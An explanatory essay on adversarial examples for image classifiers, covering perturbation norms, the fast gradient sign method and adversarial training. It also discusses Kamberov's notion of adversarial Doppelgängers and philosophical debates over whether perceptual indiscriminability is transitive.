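# Indiscriminable inputs with different labels: adversarial examples and the limits of classifier robustness

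## Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "tabby" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures and usually do it well. But someone who knows how a network works inside can make it mislabel a picture by altering the picture so slightly that a person notices little or nothing. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

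*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) includes two pairs of pictures that show how differently a classifier's mistakes can look to a person. The first pair shows a cat. According to the caption, most people cannot tell the two pictures apart, yet MobileNetV2, a small neural network that Google researchers designed for phones, labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian". The second pair shows a photograph of a Labrador and a copy with calculated changes to the pixels, which MobileNetV2 labels "Weimaraner". These two pictures are visibly different, although they show the same dog.

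Kamberov offers no viewing test to support the claim about "most people". This hardly matters for the Labrador, where the difference is meant to be visible, but it matters for the cats, which are interesting only if people cannot tell them apart. Because of its basic definitions, most of the literature on adversarial examples does not keep these two cases separate.

### Labels, classes and boundaries

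To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture with three pixels is three numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), for instance x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80). A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Every possible picture of a given size is therefore a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A classifier is a rule that gives each point exactly one label. All the points with the same label make up a class, so the classifier divides the whole space into classes, including the vast regions where a person would recognise nothing in the pictures. The decision boundary is where two classes meet.

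In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain how attacks work using a linear classifier, the simplest kind. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks the label by the sign of the total. For example, a classifier might compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ + 0.75 and assign label A when the score is zero or more and label B when it is negative. The picture x above scores 1.00 − 0.20 − 1.60 + 0.75 = −0.05, so its label is B. The decision boundary is the plane where the score is zero, and x lies just to one side of it. A neural network computes a score for every label through many layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step between them, and returns the label with the highest score. It also has a decision boundary, though one far too complicated to draw.

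A label can only be called wrong by comparison with a true label. In practice, true labels come from people who have looked at the pictures in a data set. Test accuracy is the share of pictures in a test set, which the developers keep out of training, on which the classifier agrees with those people. But a test set contains only a small fraction of possible pictures, and usually not one that somebody has just altered. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) therefore assume a "ground-truth classifier", which they interpret as the way a human would classify any input, with a spare value for inputs that show nothing relevant. Their example sorts pandas from wombats. A panda photograph with noise added is no longer a photograph, but a human would still call it a panda, so the ground truth does too. The assumption is sensible but strong, since a picture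 that nobody has labelled has no recorded true label to check against.

### Distances and budgets

Suppose somebody changes the three-pixel picture to x′ = (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The pixels have moved by 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the pictures, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04. Both come from the ℓp norms, which are calculated by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root; ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the choice of norm determines what kind of change counts as small. A limit on the ℓ∞ distance lets every pixel move by the same amount, whereas p = 1 favours changes to a few pixels.

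The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance an attacker may move a picture. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the most common budget for CIFAR-10 as an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031. This is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The third pixel of x′ would put it slightly over that budget. When every number in a picture changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance grows with the size of the picture but the ℓ∞ distance does not. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

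The change from x to x′ raises the score from −0.05 to 0.09, which alters the label. A much smaller change in the right direction would also have been enough. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the other two by 0.01 adds 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 to the score, which brings it to zero and makes the label A. Raising all three pixels by 0.01 moves the input the same distance by either measure, but the effects partly cancel, so the score falls to −0.06 and the label stays at B.

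### From the first examples to the present

Spammers were evading filters for years before deep networks became a concern. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a picture a label of their choosing. They succeeded with every network and picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a well-known network at the time, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on a 255-step scale. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time under noise that left the digits hardly readable, but calculated changes roughly a sixteenth as large made it wrong every time. Examples made for one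 network often misled others too, including some trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step that needs little computation. Despite much later work on attacks and defences, the problem remains. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count robustness to small norm-bounded changes among the field's "toy" problems and call it "largely unsolved to this day". Salvatore and colleagues likewise write that after a decade of work neural networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision.

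Kamberov's Weimaraner comes from that step, the fast gradient sign method, which takes little computation. Developers train a network using a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The method moves every pixel by exactly ε in that direction. For a linear classifier with two labels, this is the worst possible change within an ℓ∞ budget, as in the three-pixel case, but for a neural network it is an approximation that works surprisingly often. The attacker chooses ε. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, explains that a larger value makes a wrong label more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect.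 Kamberov's caption gives no ε for the Labrador, but it was probably large, since the change is plain to see.

### The standard definition

Petersen and Zech define an input x′ as an adversarial example to x when x′ lies within the permitted distance of x, both inputs have the same true label (other than the spare value for irrelevant inputs), and the classifier is right about x but wrong about x′. Research papers often leave out the second condition. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful when the network's label for the altered picture differs from the correct label of the original. The two definitions agree as long as no change within the permitted distance can alter the true label. This is usually too obvious to state, since changing the brightness of a picture of a truck by eight steps does not make it a picture of a frog.

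Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the classifier correctly labels the picture and every other point within the budget ε of it. Researchers can't check all those points, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. High test accuracy doesn't guarantee any robust accuracy. One network that Salvatore and colleagues examined, trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way without any defence, had a test accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

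The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while it is learning and train it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by mixing ordinary pictures with freshly attacked ones throughout training, giving the two equal weight. On handwritten digits, the error rate on pictures attacked by the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still got an attacked picture wrong, though, its average confidence was 81.4%. As a control, they trained a network on pictures with random noise of the same size added, and it did about as badly as one with no such training (86.2% or 90.4% errors, depending on the kind of noise). *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) states the general aim, which is to choose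 the network's parameters to make the loss small at the worst point within ε of each training picture. Greater robustness tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, even in the most robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares.

Adversarial training needs a label for each attacked picture, and it reuses the original picture's label instead of having a person provide a new one. Goodfellow and colleagues write that a heuristic labeller "that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human one. So the training, like the measurement, assumes that a small change cannot alter the true label.

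### What the norms stand in for

Zhang and Evans say that an adversarial example should be visually indistinguishable from a natural picture, but that this depends on human perception, which is hard to define rigorously. They therefore use the ℓ∞ norm, the most popular alternative. Rando and colleagues also describe the norm as a proxy for visual similarity. Without some such limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog and claim success. The substitution is now so routine that readers may barely notice it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs that look to the human eye like two identical pictures, and in the next sentence restates this as a very small norm.

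Those are different claims, and the early papers already blur them. Szegedy and colleagues call their perturbations both "hardly perceptible" and "imperceptible", but a hardly perceptible change is still perceptible. Goodfellow and colleagues use ε in two different ways. On photographs, their ε of 0.007 matches the smallest step that the image file can record. On handwritten digits, their ε is 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which they justify by noting that people can still read the digits easily. The second change is clearly visible, but it leaves the digit the same. A budget can thus mean "nobody can see this" or "nobody would change their answer because of this", and readers cannot tell from a robust accuracy figure which was meant.

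Zhang and Evans concede that ℓp distances do not adequately measure perceptual similarity, and that slight geometric changes to a picture can also make a classifier mislabel it. For example, moving a thin white line one pixel to the left can change a row of three pixels from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0). The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible, although hardly anyone would notice the shift in a full-sized photograph. Kamberov goes further and doubts that distances of this kind can ever fully account for what people can and cannot tell apart. The norms are still useful because they let researchers compare defences on equal terms, and Rando and colleagues defend robustness within a norm ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

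Robustness inside the ball is necessary only if the true label stays the same throughout it. Goodfellow and colleagues expect a classifier to give a picture and its slightly altered copy the same label "for problems with well-separated classes". Trucks and frogs are well separated, but tabbies and Persians are not, because "tabby" names a coat pattern and "Persian" a breed, and some cats are both. The imaginary ground-truth classifier doesn't remove the difficulty, because if it uses more than one label, its label has to change somewhere. An adversarial example is supposed to be a mistake that a better classifier would not make. But if the classes shade into one another, must every classifier, however good, give different labels to some inputs that nobody can tell apart?

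## When two inputs are indiscriminable

Kamberov takes the definition of indiscriminability from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Identity and Discrimination* (1990). Two inputs are indiscriminable to a subject at a given time if the subject cannot then activate the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. Activating knowledge means acquiring it or using what one already knows. A Doppelgänger of an input is any other input indiscriminable from it.

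The definition concerns what the subject can find out, which may be more than the subject has found out so far. The two drawings in a spot-the-difference puzzle look alike at first, but they are discriminable because a reader who keeps looking can find the missing button. The knowledge also has to be of the relevant kind. A viewer who is told that two photographs come from different files knows that they are distinct without being able to see it. Kamberov does not specify which kinds of knowledge are relevant, though for pictures he presumably means what people can learn by looking. He also uses "unable" rather loosely, since he counts two pictures as indiscriminable if they differ only in regions that the viewer does not attend to, for example because nothing there stands out. That is reasonable for a glance of a fifth of a second, but a viewer who has a minute can attend to those regions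 too.

### Who is looking, when and how

A pair of inputs can be indiscriminable to one person and not to another. Someone with red-green colour blindness may see no difference between a red and a green that most people can tell apart. A person's ability to tell inputs apart also changes with time. Someone who has just come in from bright sunshine cannot tell dark greys apart in a dim room, but can ten minutes later.

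How the inputs are presented matters just as much. When two pictures are side by side, the viewer has to look back and forth and may miss a small change. If they alternate in the same place with no gap, the changed part flickers and is easier to notice. Astronomers used this method in the blink comparator, which switches between two photographs of the same patch of sky, and Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto with one in 1930. Comparing from memory is much less precise than either way of viewing. People with absolute pitch can name perhaps a hundred pitches from memory, but they can tell thousands apart when they hear them in close succession. For Kamberov's two cats, a flicker test might well reveal a difference that people miss side by side.

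People also see a picture only as a screen displays it. On an ordinary screen with 255 brightness steps, pixel values of 0.501 and 0.502 both round to step 128. Two inputs that differ only in this way produce exactly the same light, so no one can tell them apart on that screen.

### Looking the same without being similar

Indiscriminability is weaker than identity. Every input is indiscriminable from itself, but it usually also has Doppelgängers, which are other inputs indiscriminable from it. Kamberov calls an input "optimal" if it has none. He thinks it highly unlikely that every input is optimal, because people have limited time and capacity to make observations.

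Indiscriminability also differs from close similarity. The Labrador and its altered copy are similar, but anyone can tell them apart. Conversely, two stimuli can be physically very different and still look the same. Such stimuli are called metamers, and the best understood are colours. Light is a mixture of wavelengths, and measuring its strength every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gives 31 numbers. Daylight colour vision relies on three kinds of cone cell, each of which responds to a differently weighted sum of those numbers, so the eye reduces 31 numbers to three. Any change to the light that leaves all three sums the same is invisible, and there are 28 independent directions in which such a change can go. This is why a screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light, and why two fabrics that match under a shop's lamps can clash in daylight, which changes the mixture of wavelengths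 each fabric reflects.

Whole pictures can be metamers too. Away from the centre of gaze, vision registers texture better than the exact position of each detail. Vision scientists can therefore rearrange the outer parts of a picture drastically without a viewer noticing, as long as the viewer keeps looking at the centre. Kamberov counts both colour and image metamers as Doppelgängers. The original and rearranged pictures are far apart pixel by pixel, so a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget would exclude such pairs, even though they are indiscriminable under the right viewing conditions.

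### Just noticeable differences

Kamberov's most concrete example of a set of Doppelgängers comes from the nineteenth-century experiments of Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner on the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a weight, brightness or other quantity that a person can detect. According to Weber's law, this difference is a constant fraction k of the starting value. Kamberov writes w for 1 + k and takes the Doppelgängers of x to be all the other values between x/w and xw. If k is 0.1, the Doppelgängers of 100 lie between about 90.9 and 110. The lower limit is x/w rather than x − kx so that the relation is symmetric. If it were x − kx, which is 90 here, 90.5 would be a Doppelgänger of 100, but 100 would not be a Doppelgänger of 90.5, whose upper limit is 99.55.

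The law is an approximation, and it holds better for some senses than for others. Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's Torment*, also cites William Preyer's 1875 experiments on pitch. Within an octave, the range of tones that listeners could not tell from a given tone was wider for some tones than for others. So even for a single quantity, the smallest difference people can detect may vary.

In a typical forced-choice trial, a person compares two stimuli and has to say which is brighter, guessing if necessary. Someone with no information is right half the time. As the difference grows, the success rate climbs smoothly from 50% towards 100%, with no sharp point at which the difference becomes noticeable. Experimenters therefore pick a success rate, often 75%, and define the just noticeable difference as the difference that produces it.

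The usual explanation is noise. Each stimulus produces an internal response equal to its true strength plus a random error, and the person chooses the stimulus with the larger response. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of being right about a difference Δ is Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. A success rate of 75% corresponds to a difference of about 0.95σ. At half that difference the person is right about 63% of the time, and at a tenth of it about 53%. Distinguishing 53% from luck takes more than a thousand trials. Morrison (2015), in *Triangulating How Things Look*, treats Weber's law as a consequence of visual noise.

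On the strictest reading, a person "cannot tell" two stimuli apart if she would do no better than chance in any number of trials. On the noise model, stimuli that differ even minutely in brightness don't meet this standard, but colour metamers do, because they have the same effect on the cones. Under a second definition, two stimuli are indiscriminable if the success rate is below 75%. This is easy to measure, but the threshold is arbitrary. Williamson's definition depends instead on whether the person knows the answer. Someone who is right 63% of the time and feels that she is guessing doesn't know it on any one trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes how Williamson treats a similar case, in which someone correctly calls a shade blue when a barely different shade would not be blue. In his view, she is right by luck and therefore doesn't know that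 the shade is blue.

Interpreting "indiscriminable" in terms of knowledge suits Kamberov's purpose best, but the curve is still smooth. If an experimenter shows the woman her score after a thousand trials, she can infer that the two stimuli differ. Whether they were indiscriminable again depends on whether that kind of knowledge is relevant. When Kamberov applies Weber's law, he uses a statistical threshold to represent an inability to know. This is a reasonable idealisation, but a person's knowledge doesn't change in any particular way as her success rate rises from 74% to 76%.

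### Reflexive and symmetric

Under Williamson's definition, indiscriminability is reflexive and symmetric. Every input is indiscriminable from itself, because nobody can know the falsehood that an input is distinct from itself. If x is indiscriminable from y, then y is indiscriminable from x, because knowing that x is distinct from y is the same as knowing that y is distinct from x.

In experiments, people sometimes report a difference between two presentations of the same stimulus because of noise, and a listener may be better at telling two tones apart when the louder one comes second. Experimenters can handle the order effect by testing both orders and counting a pair as discriminable if people can tell the stimuli apart in either order. Judgements of similarity are harder to handle because, as Kamberov notes, they are often asymmetric.

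Mathematicians call a set with a reflexive and symmetric relation a tolerance space. Christopher Zeeman studied such spaces in the 1960s, and Tim Poston later built a geometry on the limits of what senses and instruments can discriminate. In Zeeman's metric version, two points are within tolerance if the distance between them is less than a fixed ε, which is essentially how a perturbation budget works. Weber's law also fits this definition on a logarithmic scale, because y lies between x/w and xw exactly when log x and log y differ by less than log w. Kamberov shows that the topology Weber's law generates, a more abstract structure built from the sets of Doppelgängers, does not come from any metric. But a distance with a cut-off still identifies every pair of Doppelgängers correctly, so his doubts about distances matter little for a single quantity such as loudness. They matter more for pictures,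 where metamers can be far apart.

### The dispute over transitivity

A relation is transitive if it holds between x and z whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z. Under Weber's law with k = 0.1, indiscriminability is not transitive. A person cannot tell 100 from 108, or 108 from 116, but can tell 100 from 116, because 116 is above the upper limit of 110 for 100. After Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), philosophers generally took it for granted that indiscriminability is not transitive.

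In 1975 Crispin Wright offered a proof that indiscriminability is not transitive, which *Perceptual Indiscriminability* (de Clercq and Horsten, 2004) restates and defends. Suppose that indiscriminability is transitive and that a colour appears to change smoothly from red to orange. Take two stages that a person can tell apart but that are close enough for every stage between them to match one or the other. No stage can match both, since transitivity would then make the two ends match. The stages between them therefore fall into two groups, one matching the start and the other matching the end. By transitivity again, the person can tell every member of one group from every member of the other. There must then be a visible jump where the groups meet, which contradicts the assumption that the change looks smooth.

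De Clercq and Horsten think the argument needs less than this. They assume that some physical quantity varies continuously, that a person can tell two of its values apart, and that the person cannot tell apart any two values closer than some amount d. A series of steps smaller than d then connects the two distinguishable values. They prove by induction that transitivity must fail somewhere in this series, but a quicker proof uses the first value that the person can tell from the starting value. The person can tell these two values apart, but cannot tell either of them from the value just before the later one.

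Delia Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, rejects the conclusion. In *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, Graff (1997) imagines a row of thirty colour patches in which each looks the same as its neighbours, the first looks red and the last looks orange. Somewhere in the row there would have to be two neighbouring patches that look the same although one looks red and the other doesn't. Graff finds this close to nonsense, because if one patch looks red and another doesn't, they don't look the same. The row is a version of the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. She thinks this version is harder to escape, because it is easier to give up the idea that one grain never matters than the idea that things which look the same share their apparent colour.

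Graff replies that such a row cannot exist, or at least that the usual evidence does not establish it. Suppose Olivia sees the patches two at a time. Patch 15 looks the same as patch 14, and later it looks the same as patch 16. Following Frank Jackson, Graff points out that patch 15 may have looked different on the two occasions, as a paint sample can look red against one background and pink against another. Combining the two results would be like combining comparisons of people's heights from different years. Michael may be taller than Graham in 1990, Graham taller than Dan in 1985, and Dan taller than Michael in 1995, yet nobody concludes that "taller than" is not transitive. Diana Raffman, another critic of the standard view, finds a similar shift in how people apply words such as "red". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that speakers who go through a series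 pair by pair change categories between pairs.

Graff also denies that a change must contain stretches that look uniform in order to look continuous. An object in continuous motion is never still for any length of time, so a motion that looks continuous should not need to look still over short intervals either. For any distance, however small, the object only has to appear to move less than that distance over a short enough interval. But seeing ever smaller movements takes unlimited powers of discrimination, so Graff concludes that either people have such powers or nothing ever looks continuous in this sense. De Clercq and Horsten answer that she has taken a mathematical definition of continuity and put "it appears that" in front of it. Wright needs only that successive stages look the same, with no visible jump.

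The remaining assumption is that powers of discrimination are finite, and the two sides disagree about it in the case of a clock. The hour hand seems still over any twenty seconds but has visibly moved after an hour. De Clercq and Horsten say that over twenty seconds the hand looks to be in the same place. They quote a later paper in which Graff suggests instead that the hand's apparent position changes all the time and people fail to notice. De Clercq and Horsten call this absurd, because people would then have no direct access to whether two things look the same to them.

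The dispute has limited bearing on Doppelgängers because it is mostly about how things look. Farkas, in *Indiscriminability and Sameness of Appearance*, explains sameness of appearance through the character of an experience, or how things appear to the person having it, while Williamson defines indiscriminability by what the person can know. Kistler quotes the philosopher David Armstrong on three samples of cloth that differ very slightly in colour. Exact similarity in a given respect is logically transitive, so if the first sample matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third, the matching samples cannot all be exactly similar. Graff may be right that sameness of appearance is transitive in the same way. But if the hour hand's apparent position can change without anyone noticing, people can also fail to know that two positions are distinct even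 when they look different. Her explanation of the clock therefore allows indiscriminability in Williamson's sense to be non-transitive.

Jackson's point about pairs is harder to dismiss, because Williamson's definition is also relative to an occasion. The remedy is to use the same viewing conditions for every pair, for example by showing each pair side by side on the same screen for two seconds. This defines a single relation over all inputs, so one can ask whether it is transitive. Patch 15 may still look different depending on its partner, but its pixel values stay the same, so a classifier that receives only patch 15 gives it the same label whichever patch Olivia saw beside it.

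Noise raises a more serious difficulty for de Clercq and Horsten, who assume that a person cannot discriminate differences below some amount d. If that means doing no better than chance, the noise model suggests that no such amount exists for a quantity such as brightness. On this strict reading, two stimuli are indiscriminable only if their effects on the senses follow exactly the same distribution, and that relation is transitive because it is a kind of equality. With a threshold of 75%, however, d exists by definition and transitivity fails. The same is true if the standard is knowledge on a single occasion, as long as a barely better-than-even guess does not count as knowledge. Kamberov's theory is about knowledge, so the case for non-transitivity holds for his purposes, though it depends on where one sets the standard.

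Some philosophers attribute the failure of transitivity to perception itself. Benj Hellie argues that transitivity fails because colour vision represents colours inexactly, roughly as a range instead of a point. Charles Pelling replies that Hellie has not conclusively shown that vision is inexact. Pelling identifies a class of experiences that might represent either exactly or inexactly, and argues that they lead to failures of transitivity in both cases.

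Indiscriminability for "most people", as in Kamberov's caption, can also fail to be transitive for a simpler reason, even if Graff is right about every individual. Suppose three viewers look at pictures a, b and c. The first can't tell any of them apart, the second can tell only c apart from the other two, and the third can tell only a apart from the other two. Indiscriminability is transitive for each viewer. But two of the three can't tell a from b, and two can't tell b from c, while only one can't tell a from c.

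### Telling two things apart with a third

When indiscriminability is not transitive, people can sometimes discriminate indirectly between two inputs that they can't tell apart, by comparing each with a third. With k = 0.1, nobody can tell 100 from 108 by comparing them, but 116 matches 108 and doesn't match 100. A person who makes both comparisons can work out that 100 and 108 are distinct, since a single value could not both match 116 and fail to match it. Goodman built indirect discrimination into his account of colour appearances, in which two appearances are identical only if they match exactly the same appearances.

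With the right comparison stimuli, the method can separate any two values on an unbounded scale that follows Weber's law. For example, a person can tell 100 from 100.1 by comparing both with a third value between 110 and 110.11. If indirect discrimination counts, two inputs are indiscriminable only if they have exactly the same matches, and no two different values on such a scale do. Indiscriminability would also become transitive, because if A has the same matches as B, and B has the same matches as C, then A has the same matches as C.

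Real observers could not use this method on very similar stimuli. Near 110, the success rate against 100 is almost the same as against 100.1, so finding a stimulus that reliably matches one but not the other would take an enormous number of trials. But observers could realistically tell 100 from 108 this way, so Kamberov has to exclude that case by definition. "The relevant kind of knowledge" must mean what the subject can learn by comparing x and y only with each other. That restriction makes sense for a person looking at two pictures with no third one available, but less sense for an investigator who has a library of comparison pictures or software that subtracts one file from the other.

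### Features, people and networks

Kamberov distinguishes indiscriminability from indiscernibility, a notion he traces to Leibniz, whose principle is that indiscernible things are identical. Two inputs are indiscernible in a given context if they have exactly the same features. Kamberov observes that many researchers use the two terms as synonyms, and he proves in his supplementary material that this is correct only if indiscriminability is transitive. Suppose that two inputs are indiscriminable exactly when they have the same features. If x is indiscriminable from y, and y from z, then all three have the same features, so x is indiscriminable from z.

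Indiscriminability is better modelled as sharing at least one feature than as having all the same features. Suppose grey a matches b and b matches c, but a doesn't match c. If a has feature p, c has feature q, and b has both, then two of these greys match if and only if they share a feature. Kamberov proves that any reflexive and symmetric relation can be represented this way, for instance by creating a feature for every group of inputs that all match one another. He says it is an open question whether brains use anything like this, and that the feature sets he can construct explicitly may be too large to be biologically plausible.

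The distinction also affects a contrast Kamberov draws between people and neural networks. He reports that human indiscriminability is widely accepted to be non-transitive in many contexts, while indiscriminability for the networks he considers is transitive, and he presents this as a significant divergence. For networks, he uses a definition from earlier work on metamers of neural networks, under which two inputs are indiscriminable to a network if they produce the same activations (the numbers its units compute) in some layer. He argues that this relation is transitive because inputs with the same activations in one layer will have the same activations in every later layer. If x and y agree from the third layer on, and y and z from the fifth, all three agree from the fifth.

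The argument needs a small correction because ResNet, one of the networks in question, has shortcuts that carry numbers past some of the layers. Two inputs can therefore agree in a bypassed layer and differ again afterwards. The argument works if one compares all the numbers passing through the network at a given depth, but then it shows only that equality is transitive. When the features are activations, Kamberov's definition for networks is what he elsewhere calls indiscernibility, whereas his definition for people is about their inability to know.

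Matching may not be transitive if it allows a tolerance. Suppose that three inputs give a unit activations of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, and that activations count as the same if they differ by less than 0.05. The first two inputs match and so do the last two, but the first and third don't, because their activations differ by 0.08. Kamberov describes a proposal by James Peters and his students to call two inputs indiscriminable if their features are within a fixed distance of each other, and he notes that this relation is generically not transitive. Conversely, matching is transitive for people under the standard that he applies to networks. Two lights that produce the same three cone responses match, and if one of them produces the same responses as a third light, all three match. Kamberov notes that studies of visual metamers assume a mathematical structure in which matching is transitive.

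So the contrast comes from using equality for networks and a tolerance for people. This makes practical sense. A network normally computes the same activations each time it receives the same picture, and researchers can read them exactly, so equality is a usable test. A brain's responses to the same picture vary between viewings, and any test on single viewings has to allow for that. But this difference in noise doesn't make transitivity a property of networks as such. Comparing labels involves no tolerance, since two inputs either have the same label or they don't, so having the same label is a transitive relation for every classifier, including a person who sorts pictures by a fixed rule.

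## Indiscriminable pairs that a classifier labels differently

A classifier labels each input separately, so it can give different labels to two inputs that nobody can tell apart. Kamberov calls an input x an adversarial Doppelgänger for a classifier if some input y is indiscriminable from x and has a different label. Indiscriminability is symmetric, so y is then an adversarial Doppelgänger too.

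### How this differs from the usual definition

The usual definition limits the distance between two inputs, whereas Kamberov's depends on who is looking, when and how. Two pictures can therefore stop being adversarial Doppelgängers when the viewer moves closer to the screen, even though the classifier, both files and the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance between them stay the same.

Kamberov also uses indiscriminability to define a distance. Two different inputs are one step apart if they are indiscriminable, two steps apart if they are discriminable but some third input is indiscriminable from both, and so on. He converts n steps into a distance of n/(1 + n), so Doppelgängers are 1/2 apart, the smallest distance possible between two different inputs. By this measure, an adversarial example is again a small change. But you can't calculate the distance without already knowing which inputs are indiscriminable,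 whereas you can calculate an ℓ2 distance from the two files alone.

Kamberov's formal definition also doesn't refer to a true label. A classifier may be wrong about both adversarial Doppelgängers, for example if it labels two matching pictures of a cat "toaster" and "lamp". It may also be right about both, since a cat can be both a tabby and a Persian. His introduction describes adversarial Doppelgängers more loosely as adversarial examples that are Doppelgängers, which suggests that one label is right and the other is wrong.

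The definition does not identify either input as the mislabeled one, so anyone who wants to repair the classifier has to decide on other grounds which label to change. It also does not require an original, an altered copy or an attacker. Two photographs taken a hundredth of a second apart can be adversarial Doppelgängers. The definition concerns only consistency, so a useless classifier that labels every picture "cat" has no adversarial Doppelgängers.

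Kamberov needs true labels to discuss accuracy, and he assumes they come from a regular classifier, one that never gives different labels to two indiscriminable inputs. Indiscriminable inputs then have the same true label, so at least one member of every adversarial pair has a wrong label. The definition of an adversarial Doppelgänger does not depend on this assumption.

### What to compare the new label with

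Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, group definitions of adversarial examples by which label they compare with the classifier's new one. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for x and c(x) the true label, and suppose an attacker moves x to a nearby point x′. Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if the classifier changes its answer, h(x′) ≠ h(x). Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the classifier mislabels the new input, h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if the classifier fails to recover the true label of the original, h(x′) ≠ c(x), because x′ is treated as a damaged copy of x.

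The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about x and moving to x′ doesn't change the true label, because h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then the same. They can disagree when either condition fails. A perfect classifier has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. But its label still changes where the true label changes, so an attack that crosses that boundary succeeds under the other two definitions. Diochnos and colleagues therefore use the error-region definition by default.

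The definition of Adversarial Doppelgängers follows the prediction-change definition but replaces "nearby" with "indiscriminable". This makes a pair easier to check in practice, because people have to compare the two inputs but not name what is in them, whereas the error-region definition requires a true label for an input that perhaps nobody has seen before.

The drawback of measuring robustness by prediction change is that a classifier can be wrong without changing its answer. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer yes only if every switch in some list is on. Suppose the true rule needs switches 1 and 2, but a classifier has learned a rule that needs switches 1 to 20. If the switches start in random positions, about ten of the twenty are off, so an attacker has to flip about ten to change the classifier's no to a yes. Making the classifier wrong takes only one flip on average,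 because once switches 1 and 2 are on, the true answer is yes and the classifier still answers no. Measuring prediction change therefore overstates how robust this classifier is to errors.

### Four pairs of pictures

Suppose one pixel in a copy of a sharp photograph of a fire engine is made one brightness step lighter. If a classifier labels the original "fire engine" and the copy "toaster", it has made a mistake under every definition above. Even someone who doubts that all pictures have true labels can accept that these two do.

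A film of 1,000 frames could show a cat turning into a dog so gradually that nobody can tell any frame from the next. If a classifier labels the first 500 frames "cat" and the rest "dog", frames 500 and 501 are adversarial Doppelgängers, but it is hard to say what the classifier has done wrong. It labels every frame correctly if the true label also changes after frame 500, and gets twenty frames wrong if the true label changes after frame 480. But people probably have no settled answer about the middle of the film, and then there is no true label to compare with. Moving the classifier's boundary to frame 480 would only make a different pair adversarial Doppelgängers. Removing the boundary would give the cat at the start and the dog at the end the same label, which is plainly worse.

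A change with a small norm can be easy to see. Suppose somebody takes a photograph of an aeroplane against a plain grey sky and makes the right half of the sky eight brightness steps lighter. The ℓ∞ distance is 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, but on an ordinary screen most people would notice an edge running down the sky. If the classifier's label changes from "aeroplane" to "ship", the altered picture is a standard adversarial example. Because people can tell the two pictures apart, they are not adversarial Doppelgängers, and a search confined to indiscriminable pairs would miss this mistake. Slightly larger budgets can alter what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print.

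Conversely, people can miss a change with a very large norm. Suppose a picture of 100 × 100 pixels has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is 100, the same as between an all-black picture and an all-white one. Yet a viewer too far away to make out the columns sees both pictures as the same even grey. If a classifier labels one "fabric" and the other "fence", they are adversarial Doppelgängers for that viewer, though no ordinary perturbation budget would include them.

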